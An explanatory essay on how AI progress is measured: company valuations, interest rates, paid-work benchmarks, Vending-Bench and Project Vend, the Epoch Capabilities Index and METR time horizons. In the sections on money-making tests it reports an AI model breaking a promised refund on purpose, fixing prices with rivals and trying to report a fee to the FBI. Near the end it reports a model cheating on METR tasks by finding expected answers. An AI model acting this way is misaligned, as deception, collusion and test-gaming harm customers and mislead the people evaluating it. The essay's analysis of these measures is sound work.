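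Anthropic's valuation also moved a great deal when its models seem to have changed little. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed some of its finances. The company sold its shares at $83 in November. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day just above $97. At one point they fell below $83, and by early December they were 45% above the sale price, too large a swing in two weeks to reflect a sensible change in anyone's estimate of what Claude can do.

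The level of the share price is more informative than its movements. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares that people have a right to receive later. For investors to earn 10% a year for ten years, the company would have to be worth $3.9 trillion in 2036. If investors then pay 20 times annual profit, and profit is 30% of revenue, Anthropic will need revenue of about $650 billion a year, a little less than ten times its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

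On these assumptions, the share price requires roughly tenfold growth in ten years. Under the AI Futures Project's relation, that growth would take about one year. Investors may expect the relation to stop holding soon, or they may see a small chance of enormous growth and a large chance that competitors take most of the profits. The price is consistent with either view, but it is hard to reconcile with a confident belief that Anthropic's revenue will keep growing tenfold every year.

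A low share price wouldn't prove that AI was weak either. If five companies sold equally powerful models and undercut one another until none made a profit, their customers would gain enormously and their shareholders very little. Bonds are even less informative about success, because bondholders get the same payment whether the company does well or takes over half of the world's office work. Anthropic's riskier debt yields around 8.5%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and that yield mainly reflects how likely investors think Anthropic is to fail.

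### Interest rates as a forecast

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a broader market test in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They argue that real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, should rise if people expect transformative AI, whether the result is good or bad. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in 2045 or dead by then. When people save less and want to borrow more, lenders can charge higher interest.

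Economists often write the relation between growth and interest rates as:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth in consumption

Here ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer. With ρ at 0.5%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If everyone were certain of 20% growth, it would be 20.5%. Chow and colleagues also compared countries over time and found that real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth.

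The test is much better at detecting near-certainty than at detecting a modest probability. Imagine two futures for the next 30 years. In one, growth stays at 2%. In the other, it is 2% for ten years and 20% for the next twenty. With the same ρ and γ, a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $47 today in the ordinary future and only $1.30 in the fast one. Investors who are unsure pay an average of the two, weighted by probability, and the average gives the interest rate:

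| Probability of the fast future | Value today of $100 in 30 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $47 | 2.5% |
| 10% | $43 | 2.8% |
| 50% | $24 | 4.7% |
| 90% | $5.90 | 9.4% |
| 100% | $1.30 | 14.5% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.3 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond, an increase that ordinary changes in the bond market could easily hide. A 10% chance of human extinction within those 30 years would add about as much, because either event would make the bond's promised payment nearly worthless.

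One objection to the argument is that people who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push interest rates down even if total output were about to rise sharply. New goods could also keep an extra dollar valuable to people who are already rich, as in Trammell's example of the string quartets, which would make γ smaller. Another objection is that a trader who bets on transformative AI in 2045 may run out of money or patience long before then. Chow and colleagues answer that the trader only has to wait for other investors to change their minds. This is a fair answer for someone who expects that change within a few years, but it helps less if most investors remain sceptical until shortly before the AI arrives.

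Interest rates also move for many reasons unrelated to transformative AI. In 1999 the US government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds that paid 3.875% a year, and in 2025 such bonds yielded around 2.5%. The 2025 yield is hard to reconcile with investors expecting a 50% chance of explosive growth by the late 2030s, but they could still expect a 10% chance.

Bond yields were rising in October 2026, but that isn't clear evidence that investors had come to expect transformative AI. Technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres, and such borrowing raises interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be useless. Ordinary bond yields also include expected inflation, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI-related price rises had been large enough to raise overall US inflation.

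One way to separate AI from these other causes is to look at bond yields around the days when companies release major AI models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) does this for releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model above, a fall means that investors expected slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, which would be a strange reaction to an impressive new AI model. The fall makes more sense if investors had expected a better AI model, or if they thought the new one threatened their wages and decided to save. The sample is small and ends before the much stronger AI models of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't settle how bond investors see those.

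## Benchmarks built from paid work

Productivity statistics are slow to reflect a better AI model, and revenue depends on prices and competitors as well as capability. A quicker approach is to give AI systems samples of paid work and have someone judge the results. The best-known tests that do this are GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and APEX-Agents. In February 2026, the best AI systems scored about 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. Depending on which score they saw, a reader could have concluded that AI could do most office work or almost none of it.

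### Where the tasks come from

To build *GDPval*, OpenAI's researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, 44 in all. They hired people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from individual jobs. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. Each project came with the original instructions and the work the freelancer had delivered.

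Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, staged its own projects to build *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on a made-up assignment, with one of them playing the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced became the setting for the benchmark's tasks.

| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
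| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | Banking, consulting and law |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Who grades | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators | An AI model with a checklist |
| To pass, the AI must | Equal or beat a professional's work | Satisfy a client as well as the freelancer did | Meet every requirement |
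| Best score at launch | 48% | 2.5% | 24% |

### From instruction to grade

In one GDPval task, the AI acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and must quote a price to a potential customer. It gets the customer's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and produces a spreadsheet. An expert in the same occupation compares this with a human professional's version without being told which is which. The AI passes if the expert prefers its version or rates the two equal.

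One RLI client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. The AI gets a photo and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Three evaluators compare its files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, made a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude and the ring wasn't good enough to count as finished work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

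In one of the simplest APEX-Agents tasks, a banker wants the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company. The AI has to find two files among roughly 170 and divide the estimated share price in one by the earnings per share in the other. An AI that used the current market price instead would get the wrong answer. A second AI model checks the answer against an expert's list of requirements, and the answer must meet all of them to pass.

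### Why the scores were so far apart

GDPval is the easiest of the three to pass, because the AI only has to do as well as one particular person. According to Brand and Burnham, the 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%, because each would also win half of the remaining 86%. So the AI was ahead of the professionals in February 2026, but by less than a reader might assume from the 74%.

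APEX-Agents gives no credit for partly correct work. At its launch, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, met an average of 39.5% of a task's requirements but passed only 24.0% of the tasks. While writing the tasks, the experts tested their ideas on leading models and made the tasks harder in response, so the low scores at launch were partly by design.

The low RLI scores have more to do with the kind of work tested. Most projects produce visual or audio work, and AI models were much weaker at video and 3D design than at text. The test also leaves out some work that AI does well, such as back-end programming, which Mazeika and colleagues excluded because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it on their web platform.

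Task length explains less of the difference in AI scores than one might expect. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet AI scored far lower on it than on GDPval. Within GDPval, AI did worse on longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the RLI. Current models can take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, and still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person would write down quickly.

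Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between GDPval and the RLI to both teams' use of custom tasks. But most RLI projects were real commissions, so differences in the kind of work and the pass mark seem more important.

### What the tests leave out

All three tests omit much of what makes office work difficult. Brand and Burnham point out that the AI gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Nobody answers its questions or asks for changes. In GDPval and the RLI it also receives only the files it needs, whereas an employee may have to find the right version of a spreadsheet among dozens. The APEX-Agents folders are deliberately messy, with duplicates and unrelated projects, but the AI still doesn't need to know the firm's policies or strategy.

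A perfect score would still leave much of the job undone. The 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers Mercor surveyed said the core activities of their profession took 47% of their time, and the rest went on things like meetings, messages and administration.

The developers accept most of this. Patwardhan and colleagues tested it by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Mazeika and colleagues say that an AI with a perfect RLI score could be worse than people at tutoring or managing a project, which they had to exclude from the benchmark.

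The main defence of benchmarks built from paid work is that economic statistics lag behind AI's abilities, whereas a test can measure what a model does in the week it comes out. This is a good reason to have GDPval, although its name is too broad for a test that covers 44 occupations and no physical work.

Brand and Burnham also suspected that the tests made AI look worse than it was. In the first round of the RLI, models had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and they lacked most of the relevant software. In APEX-Agents, they had to manage 79 special tools, many of which duplicated ordinary programming tools the models already knew. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the software and tools it is given. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reran APEX-Agents with different sets of tools, but cautions that its scores aren't comparable with Mercor's because the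 models also used less reasoning. On GDPval, just telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them led experts to prefer its work 5 percentage points more often.

GDPval may also get easier over time without any improvement in AI. About 5% of its tasks, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, assume a date that has now passed, so a newer model can look up what happened.

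### Scores since February 2026

AI has improved a lot on the RLI. By July 2026 Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, because that figure covers only the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. The 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so it probably includes the rest. With so few projects, chance could move the result by almost 5 points either way, too little to explain the rise from 4%.

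Some of the rise came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety now gives each model up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticises the work before submission. But the set-up can't explain all of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 already had an improved set-up and scored only about 4%. Fable 5 also did about twice as well as either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, which both had the new set-up too. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, mainly because Fable 5 costs more to run.

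At these prices, a client who gave every project to Fable 5 might not save money. If each attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, the client would pay about $950 per acceptable result, while the freelancers charged about $600 on average. A sensible client would use AI only for the kinds of project it does well, which may be the cheaper ones. When the benchmark launched, the best AI agent completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, which was 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value.

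The February scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents predate the much stronger models of late 2026, but some of those models have been tested on newer benchmarks of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, followed closely by Kimi 3.1 Pro, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini's average score is 77.4%, which suggests that models get much of a task right more often than they finish it, as on APEX-Agents.

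### Judges who aren't spending their own money

The RLI comes closest to judging work as a paying customer would, but its evaluators are not customers. They spend an average of 11 minutes on each project and lose nothing if they miss a fault. A client might discover a fault in a ring design, for example, only when a factory tried to make the ring.

The evaluators agree with one another 94% of the time, but almost every project fails, so an evaluator who rejected everything would still agree with the others nearly every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work gets more complex. GDPval's experts, who compare work much closer in quality, agree only 71% of the time.

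AI judges are cheaper than human ones but can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, the client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match its crude 3D model. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and AI is still poor at using such programs.

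The AI judge did put the models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them. Its failure is also only weak evidence against the judge in APEX-Agents, which mostly checks facts. Vidgen and colleagues found that this judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of individual requirements.

Presentation can affect the verdict too, and how much it is worth relative to analysis depends on the buyer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score when GDPval came out and did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions. OpenAI published this result even though a rival came first, which is some reassurance that it hadn't designed the test to favour itself. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported a similar split on its own test of office work, where GPT-6 Astra beat OpenAI's previous model on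 analysis but lost to it on presentation.

### Checking the work takes much of the time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by letting AI try a task first. The expert checks the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the task without AI:

average time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − AI's win rate) × expert's own time

An expert needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task and 109 minutes to check an AI's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the comparisons. If the expert checks every attempt and redoes the task whenever GPT-5 doesn't win, the average total time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 therefore cut the average time by only 11%, even though it was about 90 times as fast as the expert.

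| AI's win rate | Average time per task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | +15% |
| 29.1% (o4-mini) | 398 minutes | −2% |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | −11% |
| 60% | 275 minutes | −32% |
| 100% | 114 minutes | −72% |

The last two rows apply the same formula with GPT-5's speed. An AI has to win about 28% of the time before it saves the user any time. This is why a user who worked this way would have gained almost nothing between GPT-4o and o4-mini, even though the win rate of OpenAI's models more than doubled. Even with a model that always won, the user would still spend 109 minutes checking its work.

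The formula treats every loss as worthless, which is too harsh. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated about half as acceptable but worse than the human's work, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. People also get quicker at checking with practice. But the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic failures. The experts thought about 3% of GPT-5's losses would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because the answer insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

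Firms can stop checking an AI's work only if the AI is consistent. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% in all eight. For tasks it passes only some of the time, users can't know in advance which attempt will succeed.

### A much cheaper test

Paying experts to write and review tasks is expensive. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that GDPval's questions cost more than $500,000 to create and that their own comparable set cost under $1,000. They have only low to medium confidence in the GDPval figure. To calculate it, they multiplied the number of reviews by the time experts took to grade a finished answer, which may differ from the time needed to review a question, and they left out the cost of writing the questions.

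To build their test suite, EconEvals, the researchers matched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations to a US government list of 2,087 work activities. But they found at least 50 suitable questions for only 143 activities, or 7%. For other work, they had one AI model play a worker asking for help and a stronger model check that the request was realistic and answerable. This lets them cover any occupation on the list, including those where hardly anyone uses AI yet.

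EconEvals ranks models in a fairly similar order to GDPval for the occupations that GDPval covers. The average rank correlation is 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. That is decent for such a cheap benchmark, and Wan and colleagues found that general benchmarks usually didn't predict GDPval any better. But a correlation between rankings doesn't show how much of the work a model can do.

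EconEvals also tests answers to questions rather than finished work, and a model can do much better at one than the other. Of the 37 real-use tests with a clear winner, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won 35, ahead of models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On APEX-Agents, the same model passed 4.7% of the tasks. Its competitors there were mostly newer, but it had clearly not learned to carry out long tasks. Wan and colleagues themselves think GDPval has better data.

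They also had an AI play workers in every occupation and estimate how long each step of a task would take with a chatbot. People rarely used Claude for 79% of the tasks that the AI predicted a chatbot would shorten by at least a quarter. This could mean that adoption is far behind capability, or that the simulated workers were too optimistic about the chatbot. Common reasons for small predicted savings included physical work, privacy, and software that the chatbot couldn't access.

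### Tests in which the model has to make money

Some researchers score models by the money they make instead of using judges. In Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs published in 2025, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it once finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended below $500. In one run it wrongly treated its deliveries as having arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

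A benchmark of separate tasks would probably miss this kind of failure. The model could write an order or set a price, but it couldn't always recover from a small mistake over several simulated months.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the same thing with real goods. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers for unusual products, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to staff, who were nearly all of its customers. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Later that year, newer models with better tools made a profit in most weeks. But when Anthropic put a similar machine in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked the AI into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation.

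Project Vend exposed the AI to customers who wanted to cheat it, as a real market would. It was otherwise much easier than a real market, because Anthropic covered the losses, employees shopped partly for fun, and no rival shop operated next door. With only one shop, we also can't tell whether a good month came from skill or luck. Andon Labs can repeat its simulation as often as it likes, but a model that does well may only have learned what the simulated customers will tolerate.

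In February 2026, in a later version of Vending-Bench, Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a simulated year, a better rate of return than Suleyman's modern Turing test requires. During the run, it promised a customer a refund and deliberately never paid it, and in a version with several competing machines, it arranged for its rivals to fix prices. Suleyman's test now includes the word "legally", and price-fixing is a crime in the US. The simulation had no regulator, and the cheated customer had no way to warn anyone else.

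## How benchmarks and economic results compare as measures of progress

Researchers can test a new model on the day it comes out, while its effect on national output may take years to appear. But a single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress, because most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. By then developers have moved on to harder tests, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 often have no useful test in common.

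### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

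expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50%, so its capability is 130. Model B scores 88%, so its capability is 150. B also scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, so that benchmark has a difficulty of about 160. Model C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is also about 160, roughly 30 points above A's, even though A and C took no test in common.

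Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates everything together from all the scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. It also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the original research, though Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

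The calculation uses no release dates, so it's reassuring that newer models generally score higher. But small differences in score are unreliable. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, Fable 5 has 162.5 points (90% range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). These ranges overlap too much to show which model is better, but the table leaves little doubt that both are better than GPT-5 from the year before.

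### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues also used the scores to check whether progress had accelerated. They fitted a line with one bend to the best scores over time, and the line fit best with the bend in April 2024. The best score rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year afterwards, or roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI scale. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the doubling they required to call it an acceleration.

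The size of the speed-up depends on where the earlier period starts. GPT-4 scored 126 points when it came out in March 2023, which was a big jump, and by June 2024 the best score had risen only to 130. Measured from GPT-4, progress had been about 3 points a year, which would make the later pace almost five times as fast.

The exact date of the bend is also uncertain. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and the best score rose 6.6 points in under three months. A sudden jump can make the estimated date earlier. But the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

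Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data to see how quickly it would detect a future acceleration. When the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected an acceleration within two or three months. But it also detected one in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. A detection therefore multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1 / 0.38, or 2.6, so someone who was 10% confident beforehand should become at most 23% confident. The two years of fast progress that followed the 2024 bend are much better evidence of an acceleration than the bend itself.

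Economic output shows no comparable change. Four-quarter US productivity growth slowed between the spring of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, and economists don't agree that AI caused the longer-term pickup since 2019. Even if productivity growth doubled from 1.5% to 3% a year, the change would take roughly three to six years to detect under the two-standard-error rule.

That comparison favors the ECI, because the productivity rule gives a false alarm only about 2% of the time. An economist who would accept a 38% false alarm rate could raise the alarm after a single year of growth at least 0.3 standard deviations above normal. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, this would catch a real doubling about 70% of the time. So a good part of the ECI's advantage in speed comes from accepting more false alarms. The rest of the delay would remain even with lower standards, because firms have to adopt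 AI before it can change what they produce.

### When a benchmark gets too easy

Benchmarks saturate, meaning scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good models from better ones. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, five extra ECI points raise a score of 50% to 62%, but a score of 98% only to 98.8%. If the benchmark has 43 problems, each is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a gain of 0.8 points is too small to show up in the score.

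FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of 43 research-level mathematics problems. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original set. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The tier went from too hard to be very informative to too easy in fourteen months. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated.

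The ECI has no maximum score, but it depends on benchmarks that the best models can't yet complete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says a model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If developers stopped making harder tests, the index would soon provide little information about new models.

Some newer benchmarks avoid saturation by having no top score. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much an AI can speed up numerical programs. Epoch AI points out that such a test stays useful even after AI beats people at it. Two Epoch AI researchers discuss in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can help people build new benchmarks faster.

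Unlike benchmark scores, economic output can always rise further, but it can't measure progress among models too weak to do much paid work. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, as Ho and colleagues note, but neither did a noticeable amount of paid work, so the improvement would never have been detectable in GDP. Easy benchmarks are better for measuring this kind of progress.

### Errors, leaks and different set-ups

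Benchmarks can also mark correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in repairing open-source software, and automatic tests check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct repairs. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who repaired everything correctly might score only 84%.

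OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. This makes very high scores suspicious, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct repairs. After developers had been reporting scores on the benchmark for a year and a half, OpenAI concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well.

FrontierMath also contained errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that corrected 42% of its problems. Official statistics can have large errors too. The estimate of productivity growth for late 2025, for example, was revised from 2.8% to 1.2%. But statisticians revise their figures on a published schedule, whereas a benchmark is corrected only when someone chooses to check it.

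Leaks matter much less to a company choosing between two models than to a researcher who wants to know how fast AI is improving. Zhu describes a price index for AI models that uses benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks with suspected leaks hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

A benchmark score can depend even more on the set-up than on the questions. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, it had two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the AI has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its standard software. It measured 99.9%, the score OpenAI announced, with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing how much of the game the model keeps in view.

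The 99.9% score is the better guide to Astra's capability in these games, while the 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models on the same software. Both are far above the best score in March 2026, which was about 0.5%. Anyone who compared one model's standard score with another's 99.9% would badly misjudge the progress between them.

AI companies can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running many benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It can't stop developers from training their models for well-known benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open models and the best closed ones is larger than their ECI scores indicate.

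People can manipulate run rates and pull-request counts as well. National output is much harder to manipulate, but many things besides AI affect it.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than ECI points. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was 214 minutes, about 60 times as long.

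The horizon and the ECI usually rank models similarly. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained only 62%. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly doubling the horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI can accompany exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can do.

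The time horizon can easily mislead readers about office work. In February 2026 Epoch AI noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the AI to look at a screen and use ordinary programs, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes.

METR has also run short of tasks that are hard enough. It considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models reached that level in early 2026. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results and found that four growth curves fitted them equally well. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would reach 125 years of work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, it could get there as early as mid-2028.

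METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. A model cheats when it gets a passing grade without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in the test files. If time horizons double every four months, the two estimates are about a year and a half of progress apart.

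An employer would probably count cheating as failure, because a program that only passes its tests is useless to a customer. But finding a way to cheat can take skill, so the lower estimate may understate what the model could do without cheating. Customers usually discover this kind of cheating too, but perhaps only months later.

### Do economic benchmarks measure anything different?

Designers built GDPval and similar benchmarks because they think general tests miss something about paid work. Zhu tested this using scores from Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard of 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 model configurations, counting one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two. Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval, a test of working on a computer by typing commands, and two tests of AI agents that deal with customers. Only 96 configurations had scores on all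 twelve, so the main results are based on those.

Zhu first used factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The economic benchmarks did not form a group of their own, as they would be expected to if some models were particularly good at paid work and others at academic questions. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, even when Zhu allowed for three factors. A second factor would have needed a strength of 1.57 to stand out from random data, but it reached 0.91.

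Much of this general factor comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in it. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 14.9-point drop was just below the 15 points Zhu had required in advance, and with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

The second test predicted each model's score on an economic benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. The average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, a small but probably real improvement. Factor analysis found no separate economic ability, but one number per model was not quite enough to predict its economic scores.

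The tests give different results because their standards differ. Factor analysis requires a second pattern strong enough to stand out from chance in a sample of only 96, while the prediction test requires only that some extra detail helps a little. The extra detail also helped predict the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so it isn't specific to paid work. The result held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods that use decision trees.

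Zhu predicted each of the four economic benchmarks with the other three still included, so part of the success may come from one economic benchmark predicting another. A stricter test would leave out all four at once. Still, a model's general scores predict its rank on GDPval fairly well.

The correlations in Zhu's data don't establish that general benchmarks show how much paid work AI can do. If every model lost 30 points when its instructions left out an important fact, the models' ranking and all of those correlations would stay the same. This kind of analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share, but such a weakness could explain why high scores haven't led to much output.

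### Why better scores haven't produced much output

Epoch AI blames the kind of task that benchmarks need. Designers choose tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, so that they can test every new model quickly and cheaply. Epoch AI compares this to searching under a streetlight, because researchers track what they can easily measure.

Solving one task can also reveal another that nobody had thought of as separate. Epoch AI's staff, for example, write questions to prepare for podcast interviews. If AI wrote better questions than they do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. A benchmark of written questions would then be saturated, but the podcast would still need a person.

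A more recent test supports this explanation. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The test covers only one organization, whose work is unusual. Epoch AI's polling suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

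A gap between benchmarks and real work doesn't necessarily make benchmarks bad at tracking progress. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls the gap a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may reduce the length of tasks a model can do by a constant factor. For example, a model that can do 10-hour benchmark tasks might manage only 1-hour tasks in a real office. If these lengths double every four months, models would be able to do 10-hour office tasks after 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Performance in real work would then lag behind benchmarks but improve at the same rate.

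The evidence on computer use fits this idea reasonably well. Horizons on computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but were growing at about the same rate, two doublings a year. At that rate, AI's ability to operate ordinary programs would be about three years behind its ability on METR's main tasks. That lag is long enough to explain why an acceleration in 2024 hasn't yet changed much office work, even without counting the time firms need to reorganise.

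However, the gap between AI models' performance on benchmarks and on other work could widen if companies improve models faster on what benchmarks test than on everything else. Whether this happens depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. Companies may collect training data separately for each subject they want to improve, or models may have some general ability that helps with everything. If the first explanation is right, rising scores are weak evidence about work that no benchmark covers.

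Some results favour the second explanation. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, so companies probably didn't train for it. Models also rebuild software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But success is easy to check in both games and programming, so neither result shows that the same progress carries over to work where it is harder to check, such as managing a difficult client.

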